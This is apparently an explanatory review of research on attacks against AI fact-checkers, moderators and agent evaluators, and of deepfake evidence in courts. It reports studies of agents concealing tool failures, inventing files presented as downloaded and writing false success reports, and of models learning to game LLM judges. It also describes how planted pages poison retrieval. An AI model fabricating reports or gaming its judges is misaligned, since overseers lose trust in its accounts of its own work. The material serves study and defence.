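Eight short passages, together less than a page of text, made up 64.8% of what DEFAME retrieved at the 1% level. PoisonedRAG's passages made up almost the same share, 65.6%, but reversed fewer verdicts, so the passages' content mattered as well as how easily the system found them.

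Some of the reversals may have nothing to do with the planted text. The models' answers vary from run to run, and the researchers had selected claims that each system got right the first time. The results tables include no repeat run without planted text. The crudest attack, which planted only the claim itself or a flat denial of it, reversed 14.6% of InFact's verdicts at the 1% level and 16.4% at 8%. If most of those were random changes, Fact2Fiction's true effect would be smaller than reported, though still large.

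One defence helped considerably, although the researchers describe current defences as ineffective. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by similarity and removes the more tightly packed group, since planted passages tend to resemble one another. At the 1% level, it cut Fact2Fiction's success from 42.4% to 26.0% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% on InFact. With this filter, each system still gave some kind of wrong verdict on about 47% of the claims. The test didn't measure how much genuine evidence the filter removes when nobody has planted anything.

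Rewording the claim before checking it helped less, lowering the attack's success rate to 39.4% on both systems. Looking for unnatural wording did not help, because the planted passages read as naturally as the genuine ones.

### When published reasons help the forger

Fact-checkers publish their reasons so that readers can judge the verdict, but a forger can also learn from them what to contradict. In one example, a system rejects a claim that a New Zealand food bill bans gardening, because the bill leaves people free to grow food for themselves. A forger who has read that explanation knows that the false text has to dispute this freedom, since repeating the claim won't be enough.

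Fact2Fiction uses the fact-checker's reasons to decide what to write and which questions to give the most text. The second use matters more when the forger can plant only a little. Against InFact at the 1% level, the attack's success fell from 46.0% to 43.4% when it ignored the reasons in deciding what to write, and to 33.6%, slightly below PoisonedRAG's, when it spread its text evenly over all the questions. At 8%, ignoring the reasons in deciding what to write lowered success by 6.6 points, and spreading the text evenly lowered it by 3.0.

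Withholding reasons would therefore hinder a forger with few passages but not stop one with many. It would also make planted sources harder to expose, because readers could no longer see that a verdict depends on an unfamiliar website and check the site.

A fact-checker could instead publish its reasons but exclude pages that first appeared after someone asked it about the claim. This would prevent a forger from tailoring a page to those reasons. The fact-checker would need an independent archive to date the pages, because a forger can put any date on a page. The exclusion would also make it miss genuine evidence that emerged later.

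### One false document among three

Newer models are vulnerable too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash three documents about each of 638 claims and replaced none, one, two or all three with false ones. The models chose among six verdicts, from true to false with an option for uncertain. The most damaging false documents on average were genuine ones with a key name, number, date or relation changed. These are GPT-5.4's results with such documents, using four methods of checking:

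| Method | Correct, no false documents | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct judgement | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| Arguing both sides, then judging (RAFTS) | 51.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Checking each fact separately (SAFE) | 49.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% | 4.4% |
| Assessing the evidence in stages (STEEL) | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

Checking each fact separately did much worse than a single judgement once one document was false. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash the gap was smaller but in the same direction, 27.1% against 39.2%. Splitting helps in the Connery example because each question starts a new search, which may miss the planted page. Here every method received the same three documents, and splitting a claim without searching again gives a false document several chances to mislead the judge.

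GPT-5.4's collapse when it argued both sides is less severe on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. One false document lowered its score on that scale from 82.5% to 61.4%, so many of its wrong verdicts must have been close to the right one. A forger who only wants to create doubt may still be satisfied if a true claim is rated half true.

Resistance to hidden instructions did not carry over to false facts. When two of the three documents contained instructions to give a particular verdict, GPT-5.4 with the staged method was still right 53.3% of the time, about the same as with clean evidence. Its accuracy was only 17.1% when two of the documents contained altered facts.

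### Filters, agreement and reputation

Defences against planted text are scarce. The 2025 survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* lists 53 attacks, fewer than a quarter of which have a matching defence, according to Qazi and colleagues.

Their own filter, GLAD, takes 20 retrieved passages and discards the ten that fit least well with the rest in meaning and vocabulary. It removed 70–86% of the planted passages, but discarding ten at random would remove about half. An older filter, RAGDefender, removed only 27–38%, which is worse than chance. The test also doesn't closely resemble live fact-checking. The researchers contaminated only the evidence used to train the fact-checking model, not the evidence for the test claims, and they didn't design the planted text to evade the filter.

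Another defence looks for agreement between websites. *MIRAGE: Defending Long-Form RAG Against Misinformation Pollution* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares sentences from different retrieved pages and keeps those that support one another, with a little extra credit for reputable sites. If too many sentences conflict or too few sites agree, the system ignores the search results and answers from the model's memory. The researchers tested it on long factual answers, not verdicts. With half the passages corrupted, the defence raised GPT-4o-mini's factual accuracy score from 53.9% to 83.4%. With all of them corrupted, the score rose from 39.9% to 78.0%.

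The second gain came mostly from memory, since the system rejected every set of fully corrupted passages and GPT-4o-mini scored 75.9% without search. Memory helps much less with claims about yesterday's news. The test was also easier for the defence because the researchers corrupted each passage separately, so the false passages often contradicted one another. A competent forger would put the same lie on every page, and Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated falsehoods may look trustworthy.

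Agreement among pages is good evidence only if the pages are independent. Suppose each independent page supporting a claim triples the odds that the claim is true. Five such pages multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. Five pages by the same forger should count as one at most, so a system that treats them as independent overstates their weight by a factor of at least 81.

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) measured the drawbacks of some of these defences in a test of shopping advice. For each of 225 products, they saved ten pages from a live web search and replaced a real brand with an invented one on some of them. When they altered the top three pages, the share of answers recommending the invented brand ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the most easily misled of the 12 models.

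| Defence | Effect on fake recommendations | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to be sceptical | Rose by 10.5 points on average | Rose by 24 points for commercial models |
| Requiring a brand to appear on four of the ten pages | About 90% removed | 52–73% of genuine recommendations lost |
| Showing professionally edited pages first and user-written ones last | Fell from 50.4% to 42.1% of answers | Tested on six open models only |

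The sceptical instruction backfired even though it told models to look for agreement between sources. Luo and Chen think it drew attention to the unfamiliar brand, which the models would otherwise have ignored.

Reputation is also hard to judge for a new website. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, propose rating a site by the articles it has published, as expert fact-checkers do. That would expose a site full of falsehoods, but a forger could first have a language model fill a new site with accurate articles, then add the false one. Giving less weight to new pages might also help, but it would penalise genuine reports of recent events. Published research has not yet shown how well it works.

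### False pages on the open web

Journalists have shown that planted pages can affect what widely used chatbots recommend. In a demonstration for China Central Television's consumer rights show in March 2026, an industry insider used commercial software to promote a fitness tracker that didn't exist. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), the software produced reviews by fictional customers and praise from invented experts, and within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the device. Three days later, several other platforms recommended it too. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that the insider needed only a little over ten fake articles.

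In the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the journalist Thomas Germain describes posting a single article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim. The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, until Germain added a line saying that it was not satire. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

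Both hoaxes were about subjects on which no genuine page could contradict them, like the claims that Wikipedia couldn't settle in the study by Du and colleagues. Luo and Chen's results fit the same pattern. Invented places to eat appeared in 81.7% of answers, but invented phones and computers in only 22.8%, probably because models already know the real brands. Neither hoax tested a dedicated fact-checker, which might have checked who organised the championship.

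The laboratory success rates can't be applied directly to the open web. He and colleagues put their passages straight into the evidence pool, so their figures include the chance that a system retrieves a passage from about 800 others, but not the chance that a search engine finds the page in the first place. The overall risk is:

P(misled) = P(planted text reaches the pool) × P(misled, once it is there)

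The experiments estimate only the second factor. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), a study of attacks that reword the claim instead of planting evidence, argues that forgers seldom have as much control over sources as evidence attacks assume. The objection is fair for a prominent claim, where a planted page has to compete with newspapers and professional fact-checks, but weaker for an obscure or hour-old claim.

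A page's position in the search results strongly affects how often it misleads a model. When Luo and Chen altered only the top result, the two most easily misled models recommended the invented brand in 27% of answers. Altering only a lower result misled the models they tested in 1–4% of cases. A forger may be able to reach the top without building a successful website, because at least 52.4% of the top results in Luo and Chen's searches came from forums, blogs and similar sites where any account holder can post.

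### One misleading sentence beside an image

An AI content moderator usually receives a post's picture along with text from people who care about the outcome. The poster writes the caption and may appeal, and another user may report the post and say what is wrong with it. If that text changes what the model detects in the picture, a false description can get a harmless post removed or a harmful one restored.

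Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, call this failure contextual sycophancy. They asked six models questions about 499 pictures of scenes that defy common sense, so a model that relied on what is normal would answer wrongly. They then added one false sentence supporting that wrong answer. In a third version, the model first described the picture without seeing the sentence, and a second call to the model compared the description with the sentence.

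| Model | Correct, picture only | Picture with false sentence | Picture described first, sentence shown later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1's answers matched the false sentence in 92.0% of cases, but the other five models were more accurate with the sentence than without it. Even a false sentence may have helped by indicating which part of a strange picture to examine. The instructions also differed, since only the version with the sentence included an instruction to trust the picture over the text.

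GPT-5.1's result also depended on which model wrote the false sentences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote those in the main test, but when GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 was right 68.0% of the time. The 7.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a caption would mislead an AI moderator. GPT-5.1's result on 499 ordinary photos is more relevant, because most posts don't show impossible scenes. On those photos, its accuracy fell from 64.0% with no text to 39.1% with a false sentence. In JUPE, the test of explanations attached to proposed answers, false text also made judges more likely to accept wrong answers about images.

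A platform could apply the same remedy by having its model describe a picture before it reads the caption, report or appeal. Part of the benefit comes from working in two steps. GPT-5.1 reached 63.7% accuracy when it saw the false sentence in both steps, and hiding the sentence from the first step added 20.5 points. For Kimi-K2.5, hiding it lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 58.8%, so a platform would have to test the procedure on its own model.

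The second step must still take the text into account, because it often changes what a post means. A photo of a knife may be an advertisement or a threat, depending on the caption. The model should treat a caption as part of the post under review, and a user's report about the post as an allegation to check.

A false report may also include a fabricated screenshot, for example of a threatening message. The TextFake tests showed that general models often miss such fakes. If the message supposedly came from the same platform, the moderator needn't judge the screenshot, because the platform can look for the message in its own records, provided it still has them and can read them. If the message supposedly came from another service, the platform usually has only the reporter's word and the screenshot. It could then hide the post temporarily and ask the accused user for their side before imposing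 a lasting penalty.

Lai and Huang did not test a moderation system, so their results don't measure how often false reports succeed. The success rate also depends on how many reports a platform requires before it acts and whether it gives more weight to users whose past reports were accurate. Counting reports has the same problem as counting web pages, since one person with 50 accounts can file 50 matching complaints.

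## AI agents' reports on their own work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It often supplies most of the evidence about whether it succeeded. For example, when a clinic asks an agent to download the leaflet for a drug and find the recommended dose, the agent comments on each step, saves the files and writes the final report. If the download fails, the agent may write a file itself and save it in the folder under the right name.

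Some tasks can be checked exactly, for example by running a test suite on new code or comparing a customer service database with its correct state (*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, 2026). But ordinary desktop work rarely produces a signal that software can read, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), so developers often have an LLM judge read a record of the run. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge receives the task, the agent's actions and reasoning, a text version of the final page, and the first and last screenshots. Its only evidence of what happened between those screenshots is the list of actions and the agent's own reasoning.

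Developers compare agents by their success rate, the share of runs the judge approves. They may also train agents on the verdicts, either by keeping only approved runs as examples to imitate or by treating each approval as a reward. An agent's false report can therefore affect both its measured ability and its later behaviour.

### What agents report when a tool fails

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as asked. The instructions were ordinary requests in fields such as medicine and economics, with no encouragement to lie. In some tasks the file-reading tool returned an error, or the file lacked the information needed. In others the agent had to download a document before answering a question, but it had no download tool or the document didn't exist.

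GPT-5 then checked whether each final answer mentioned the problem or disclosed where the information had really come from. An agent that made up a file but labelled it as synthetic counted as honest. These are the averages for the 11 models, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets:

| What went wrong | Agent concealed the problem | Agent passed off an invented file as real |
|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | 62.5% (27.5–97.5%) | Not measured |
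| File lacked the information | 76.4% (55.0–90.0%) | Not measured |
| File unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | 53.6% (2.5–90.0%) | Not measured |
| No download tool | 72.0% (30.0–97.5%) | 22.3% (5.0–42.5%) |
| Document didn't exist | 58.4% (0–82.5%) | 44.5% (0–70.0%) |

The averages in the last row come from the models' individual rates and are slightly lower than those printed in the paper. In the third row, the agent also had to use the similar file's contents without disclosing the switch.

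In one run, an agent looking for a dose of the drug Xarelto logged "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific number with a plausible explanation. Other agents wrote whole medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested file names and analysed them as if they had downloaded them. A judge that opened the folder would find a document that agreed with the agent's report, because the agent had written both.

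These rates apply only to tasks that had already gone wrong. If tools failed on 5% of an agent's tasks and the agent concealed 60% of those failures, 3% of its reports would hide a failure. The study also doesn't show how often a judge would be misled, because GPT-5 was checking for a problem that the researchers had planted, while an ordinary judge may not know that anything failed.

Many of the tasks with broken tools or inadequate files required an answer in a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice letter, which leaves little room to report an error. In a follow-up with three models, removing that requirement lowered the rate at which they concealed the problem by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Telling them not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered it by 33 to 48 points, but they still concealed the problem in 25% to 50% of cases.

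### Invention, omission and honest error

Guo and colleagues define what they call upward deception with a function Φ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(actual run, goal)

This is true only when the report looks like a success and the run was a failure. It describes exactly the case in which a judge that trusts the report approves failed work. But it doesn't refer to what the agent had seen, so an agent that honestly misread a table would also meet the definition. The difference matters because the run's log can expose some false reports but not others:

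| | Example | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | The agent writes a medical record and presents it as a download | A failed download, then the agent creating the file |
| Omission | The agent answers from a different file without mentioning the switch | An error on one file, then the agent opening another |
| Honest error | The agent opens the right file but reads the wrong row | Nothing unusual, so the judge has to check the answer |

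The highest rate of concealment, 76.4%, is also the hardest to interpret, because an agent that answered from an inadequate file may have invented the answer or mistaken irrelevant text for the information it needed.

To exclude honest errors, *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as deceptive only if the agent had received the relevant facts and its report contradicted or left out something important in a way that could mislead the reader. In coding tasks, for example, a hidden bug doesn't count against an agent that accurately reports the tests it ran. Claude Fable 5 judged the runs and agreed with human volunteers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

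The test has 1,532 tasks, each in a neutral version and one with an added inducement to deceive. In one task, an agent preparing an aircraft maintenance record has to fetch an inspection document, but the web address returns an error. Its report has a field for the tool's status and lets it mark the work as awaiting verification. Longer tasks add new facts along the way, such as a notice withdrawing a document the agent has already relied on. These are the rates of deceptive reports in the neutral versions:

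| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.9% | 2.2% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% | 4.3% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1% | 7.2% | 50.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% | 13.2% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 20.4% | 58.3% |
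| **Average** | 9.8% | 9.7% | 31.3% |

These figures combine false claims with omissions, so the share of outright invention is lower by an unknown amount. Even so, roughly one report in ten on the shorter tasks was deceptive on average, though nobody had asked for deception, and that is a serious problem for a judge that relies on reports. The average rate was higher on the long tasks but varied widely between models, with three below 6% and four above 50%.

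With inducements, the averages rose to 51.3% for tool use, 37.3% for coding and 87.0% for long tasks. Some of that increase came from agents following instructions. In the aircraft task, the added sentence was "Users can't review the files; just return the download location," so an agent that made up a location was doing roughly what it had been told. The neutral rates are therefore the better guide to how often agents deceive unprompted.

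The neutral rates are much lower than those in the study by Guo and colleagues. This doesn't prove that newer models are more honest, because Xu and colleagues planted tool failures in only some of their tasks, and their reports had an obvious place for the agent to disclose a failure.

### Reading the account or inspecting the result

A judge can avoid much of this problem if software inspects what the agent actually changed. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides such checks for 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office programs and a 3D editor. For each application, a program reads saved files, settings or internal databases and compares them with what the task required. Each task has about seven checks on average.

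The researchers compared these checks with an LLM judge on 120 completed tasks that people had also assessed. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined the screenshots from those steps. It could ask for more screenshots.

| | Programmed check | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with the same verdict as people | 113 of 120 (94.2%) | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
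| Individual requirements with the same verdict | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because a task succeeds only if every requirement is met, so a mistake about one requirement can reverse the verdict. Many of the judge's mistakes came from details that are hard to see. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which looks almost the same in a screenshot. Other errors are inside a collapsed panel or in terminal output that has scrolled off the screen. The program reads the contents of each cell directly, so the sheet's appearance and the agent's description don't affect its result.

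Wei and colleagues don't report how many of the judge's 25 mistakes were approvals of failed work. But research, including *OSReward* (2026), has shown that judges of computer-use agents accept false accounts of progress even when screenshots contradict them.

The programmed checks needed a lot of debugging before they did this well. The researchers ran an agent on 450 easier tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with those of an LLM evaluator. The verdicts differed on 159 tasks, and the program was at fault in 76 of them. Fixing 68 of these faults raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. Without the fixes, the programs' lead over the LLM judge would have been only about six points.

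Programmed checks can also be too strict. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that existing tests, most of them scripted, had marked as failures. They found that 10.7% had succeeded and another 4.7% had failed because the task was broken. In one case, the script rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. Such errors understate agents' performance, the opposite of what happens when a judge accepts false reports.

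Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks whose results left no trace that a program could reliably check, mostly because success depended on layout or geometry. For example, a program can find an arrow and two boxes in a diagram file but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them. The 120-task comparison therefore covers only tasks that a program can reliably check. Many office tasks can't be checked this way, because no database field records whether a summary is fair or a plan is sensible.

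A judge can gather some evidence of its own even without a complete programmed check. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes judges that run small checks in the live application instead of only reading a fixed log. For example, the judge could try downloading the clinic's leaflet. If the document isn't there, the judge has reason to question where the copy in the agent's folder came from.

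### How wrong approvals inflate success rates

An agent's measured success rate depends on its true success rate (s), the share of successes the judge recognises (r), and the share of failures the judge wrongly approves (w).

measured success = s × r + (1 − s) × w

Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its tasks, and the judge approves 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The measured success rate is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 50%, which is correct only because the missed successes and the approved failures cancel out. If the agent starts writing more convincing reports and the judge approves 30% of the failures, the measured rate rises to 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%, although the agent still succeeds at half of its tasks.

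That increase could reverse a ranking. A more honest agent that succeeds at 55% of its tasks, judged with 10% wrong approvals, would score 54% and rank below the agent that succeeds at 50% and scores 60%. The distortion is larger on hard tasks. An agent that succeeds at 10% of its tasks would score 18% with 10% wrong approvals and 36% with 30%.

Plausibility capture is the tendency of judges to lower their bar for answers that come with a coherent explanation. It could lead them to approve more wrong answers even if the agent isn't lying.

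AI judges vary widely in how often they approve failed work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) compared AI judges' verdicts on 140 web-task runs with human verdicts. Two widely used judges, WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge, approved 45% and 22% of failed runs, respectively. The researchers' own judge approved 1%. It sets the criteria for success before seeing the run, finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and prioritizes them over the agent's claims.

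Using a newer model in WebVoyager's judge cut its wrong approvals from 45% to 10% but raised the share of successes it missed from 24% to 44%, so wrong approvals fell partly because the newer model was stricter.

The choice of judge had a large effect on the agents' measured success rates. On the WebVoyager tasks, the small agent Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% under the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% under the researchers' judge. GPT-5's rates were 90.6% and 71.0%. The researchers' stricter judge had missed 32% of the successes in the human-labelled runs, so its figures may be too low, and the true rates probably lie between the two.

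Developers can estimate this error by having people check a random sample of runs, but the sample shouldn't include runs used to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Training on a misled judge's verdicts

If developers train an agent on the runs that a judge approves, the agent also learns to imitate the failed runs that the judge wrongly approved. In the example with a true success rate of 50%, raising the rate of wrong approvals from 10% to 30% increases the share of failed runs in the training data from 10% to 25%. The added failures are the ones whose reports convinced the judge, so they are not a random sample of all failures.

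Reinforcement learning can strengthen the effect. In a common version, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose eight attempts at a hard task all fail. The agent admits failure in seven and gets 0 points for each, but claims success in the eighth and gets 1. The average is one-eighth of a point, so training encourages the false report and discourages the seven honest ones. A programmed check would have given all eight attempts 0, so the agent would have learned nothing from their scores.

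Controlled experiments show that models can learn to exploit a judge's other weaknesses. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's scores for answers that praised themselves. They used those scores to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of health advice. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. The model had learned to praise its answers at the expense of their quality. However, the researchers chose the bias and its strength, and in two of their eight combinations of bias and task the model never learned to exploit the bias.

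A judge can have weaknesses that nobody planted. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an agent that was repeatedly revised to improve its judged score. One revision raised the score by bringing the agent's wording closer to what the judge preferred, without making the agent any better at identifying defects.

Other results suggest that models don't learn to exploit every flaw in a judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that a model learns to exploit a flaw when it already produces the relevant behaviour often enough and the judge accepts it. In control runs where the behaviour was very rare, no exploitation appeared in 300 training steps. False reports of success probably aren't that rare, judging by the rates that Guo and colleagues and Xu and colleagues measured.

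What a model learns from one wrong approval may not carry over to other tasks. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to teach small models to answer factual questions or abstain. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised that answer, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The form of an answer carried over much more easily. When a judge rewarded long answers, the models also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A habit of claiming success is more like a form than a fact, so it might carry over too, but these models weren't agents and had no failed actions to report.

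There is therefore good evidence that training can teach a model to win approval from a flawed judge, but weaker evidence that it makes agents fabricate reports. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same agent, one on the verdicts of a judge that reads its reports and the other on programmed checks. They could then give both copies impossible tasks like those of Guo and colleagues and count the false reports from each.

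*ZeroGUI* (2025) trained agents to use graphical interfaces and found that the judge's wrong approvals did more harm than its wrong rejections. The designers therefore withheld the agent's own responses from the judge and had it rely on screenshots of the whole run. This suits tasks whose results appear on the screen, such as changing a setting. When the result is a written answer, the judge has to read that answer, and can check it only against the original document or the tool's error message.

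## Courts and arbitration

In March 2025, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, asked a California judge to decide their housing dispute, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, in their favour without a trial. They submitted videos that seemed to show a witness named Geri Haas testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's face barely moved and that the footage looped. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* (Heaton, Cleary and Navin) describes the case as apparently one of the first in which a court detected a deepfake submitted as genuine evidence.

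### How the judge exposed the fakes

Berman, writing for the electronic discovery organisation EDRM, quotes the judge's order at length. The plaintiffs had also submitted a video of Haas that appeared to be real. The judge compared it with the two suspect videos and found differences in accent, pacing, gestures and choice of words. In the suspect videos, the lips did not match the speech. In another exhibit, a photo from a Ring security camera, a man appeared in colour against a black-and-white background. The plaintiffs said that two screenshots came from Instagram and a Zoom group chat, but both had the same menu bar.

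Those clues were all in the file, and the judge found others by questioning the plaintiffs. At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones mentioned that some witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or were unreachable. The court then ordered both plaintiffs to answer questions under oath. Maridol Mendones declared that all four videos in one group involved AI, but blamed Haas for supplying the testimony.

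The judge's argument from metadata was weaker. The metadata for one of the videos listed the recording device as an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's AI features, so the judge rejected Mendones's explanation of why the witness looked robotic. But a forger can use another company's software and change the metadata afterwards. The judge suspected that someone had added some of the metadata later, including an odd copyright notice.

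On September 9, 2025, the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't file it again. They had contested the judge's tentative ruling but did not attend the hearing, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). The judge considered excluding the fakes without dismissing the case, but thought that other fakes might then go undetected. She decided against referring the plaintiffs for prosecution, which she called both too severe and an insufficient remedy. She was suspicious of four more exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them.

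An adjudicator that saw only the original file would have missed the remark about the dead witnesses and the sworn answers. It could have found the visual flaws, but only by watching the videos rather than reading a transcript. Even then, it might have accepted the videos, as the models in SLED-1400 accepted most of the damage photos from the best generators.

Visible flaws will become rarer as fakes improve. Heaton and colleagues call the Mendones video "incredibly primitive" by current standards and show a more convincing version that the organisation CivAI made with a popular consumer model. As these flaws disappear, hearings and sworn answers become more important, but a decision based on documents alone usually involves no hearing.

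### Why courts can afford a low bar

An American federal court can let a jury see a video that hasn't been proved genuine. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who says "I recorded this" is usually enough. The jury then decides how much weight the item deserves.

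This low bar for authentication is tolerable because a court has other protections against forgery, many of which an automated or documents-only procedure lacks:

| Protection | In court | In a decision on documents alone |
|---|---|---|
| A witness explains where the item came from | Usually | In writing, if at all |
| Lying is a crime | Yes, for sworn testimony | Only if the procedure requires sworn statements |
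| The other side can cross-examine the witness | Yes, at a trial | No |
| The other side can demand original files | Yes | Only if the procedure allows it |
| The forger risks more than losing the claim | Yes, including dismissal and prosecution | Only if someone investigates or reports the forgery |

An AI judge that accepts a receipt because it looks like one applies a similarly low standard, often without a court's protections. A refund chatbot typically has no sworn witness and no opposing party to ask questions, and a customer whose forgery fails may lose only the refund.

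Courts are also vulnerable at stages where they hear only one side. A federal grand jury normally hears only the prosecutor's evidence, much as a refund system receives only the customer's. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI produced the material. The government later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

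Heaton and colleagues report that a Florida woman spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages. Prosecutors dropped the charges eight months later. Courtroom protections come too late to prevent an arrest based on a screenshot.

### Proposed Rule 707: evidence that openly comes from AI

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, has been studying AI for three years. Neither of its two proposals is in force. Rule 707 would cover evidence that a party openly presents as the output of an AI system. Rule 901(c) would cover items that one side accuses the other of faking with AI.

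*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the federal judge who chairs the committee, gives both draft rules as they stood in May. Under the revised Rule 707, a party offering AI output in place of an expert's opinion would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system had applied those methods reliably to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain this, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

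Draft Rule 707 would probably apply to a deepfake detector's score if a party wanted to show it to a jury without an expert witness. Under the accompanying note, courts would consider whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar enough to the case. Good test results on clean photos would then be weak support for using a detector on a compressed screenshot. The rule would probably not stop a judge from consulting the same detector when deciding whether to admit an item, because the rules of evidence mostly don't bind judges when they make that decision.

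The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published an earlier version of Rule 707 in August 2025, then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Some commenters saw no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought that the earlier draft's term "machine-generated" covered too much.

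On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to study the revised rule further instead of publishing it for another round of comments. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version would take effect for more than three years, which means mid-2029 at the earliest.

### Draft Rule 901(c): evidence that one side calls a deepfake

At present, a judge who privately thinks a video is probably fake must still let the jury see it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine. Draft Rule 901(c) would change that, but only after the opposing party had produced some evidence of its own:

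| What the opponent does | What the party offering the item must show |
|---|---|
| Raises no challenge | A reasonable jury could find the item genuine |
| Calls it a deepfake without evidence | The same |
| Offers enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it | The judge must be persuaded that it is more likely than not genuine |

In the last case, a witness who vouches for the item would not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can fool an honest witness. If the judge admitted the item, the opponent could still attack it in front of the jury.

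A detector's flag alone might not be enough to shift the burden. In the insurance example, a flag multiplied the odds of fabrication by 18, which raised the chance from 1% to only about 15%. The same flag would raise the chance above 50% only if other evidence had already put it above 1 in 19, or about 5%. Judges don't have to calculate this way, but a challenger would be wise to bring other evidence of fabrication along with the detector's score.

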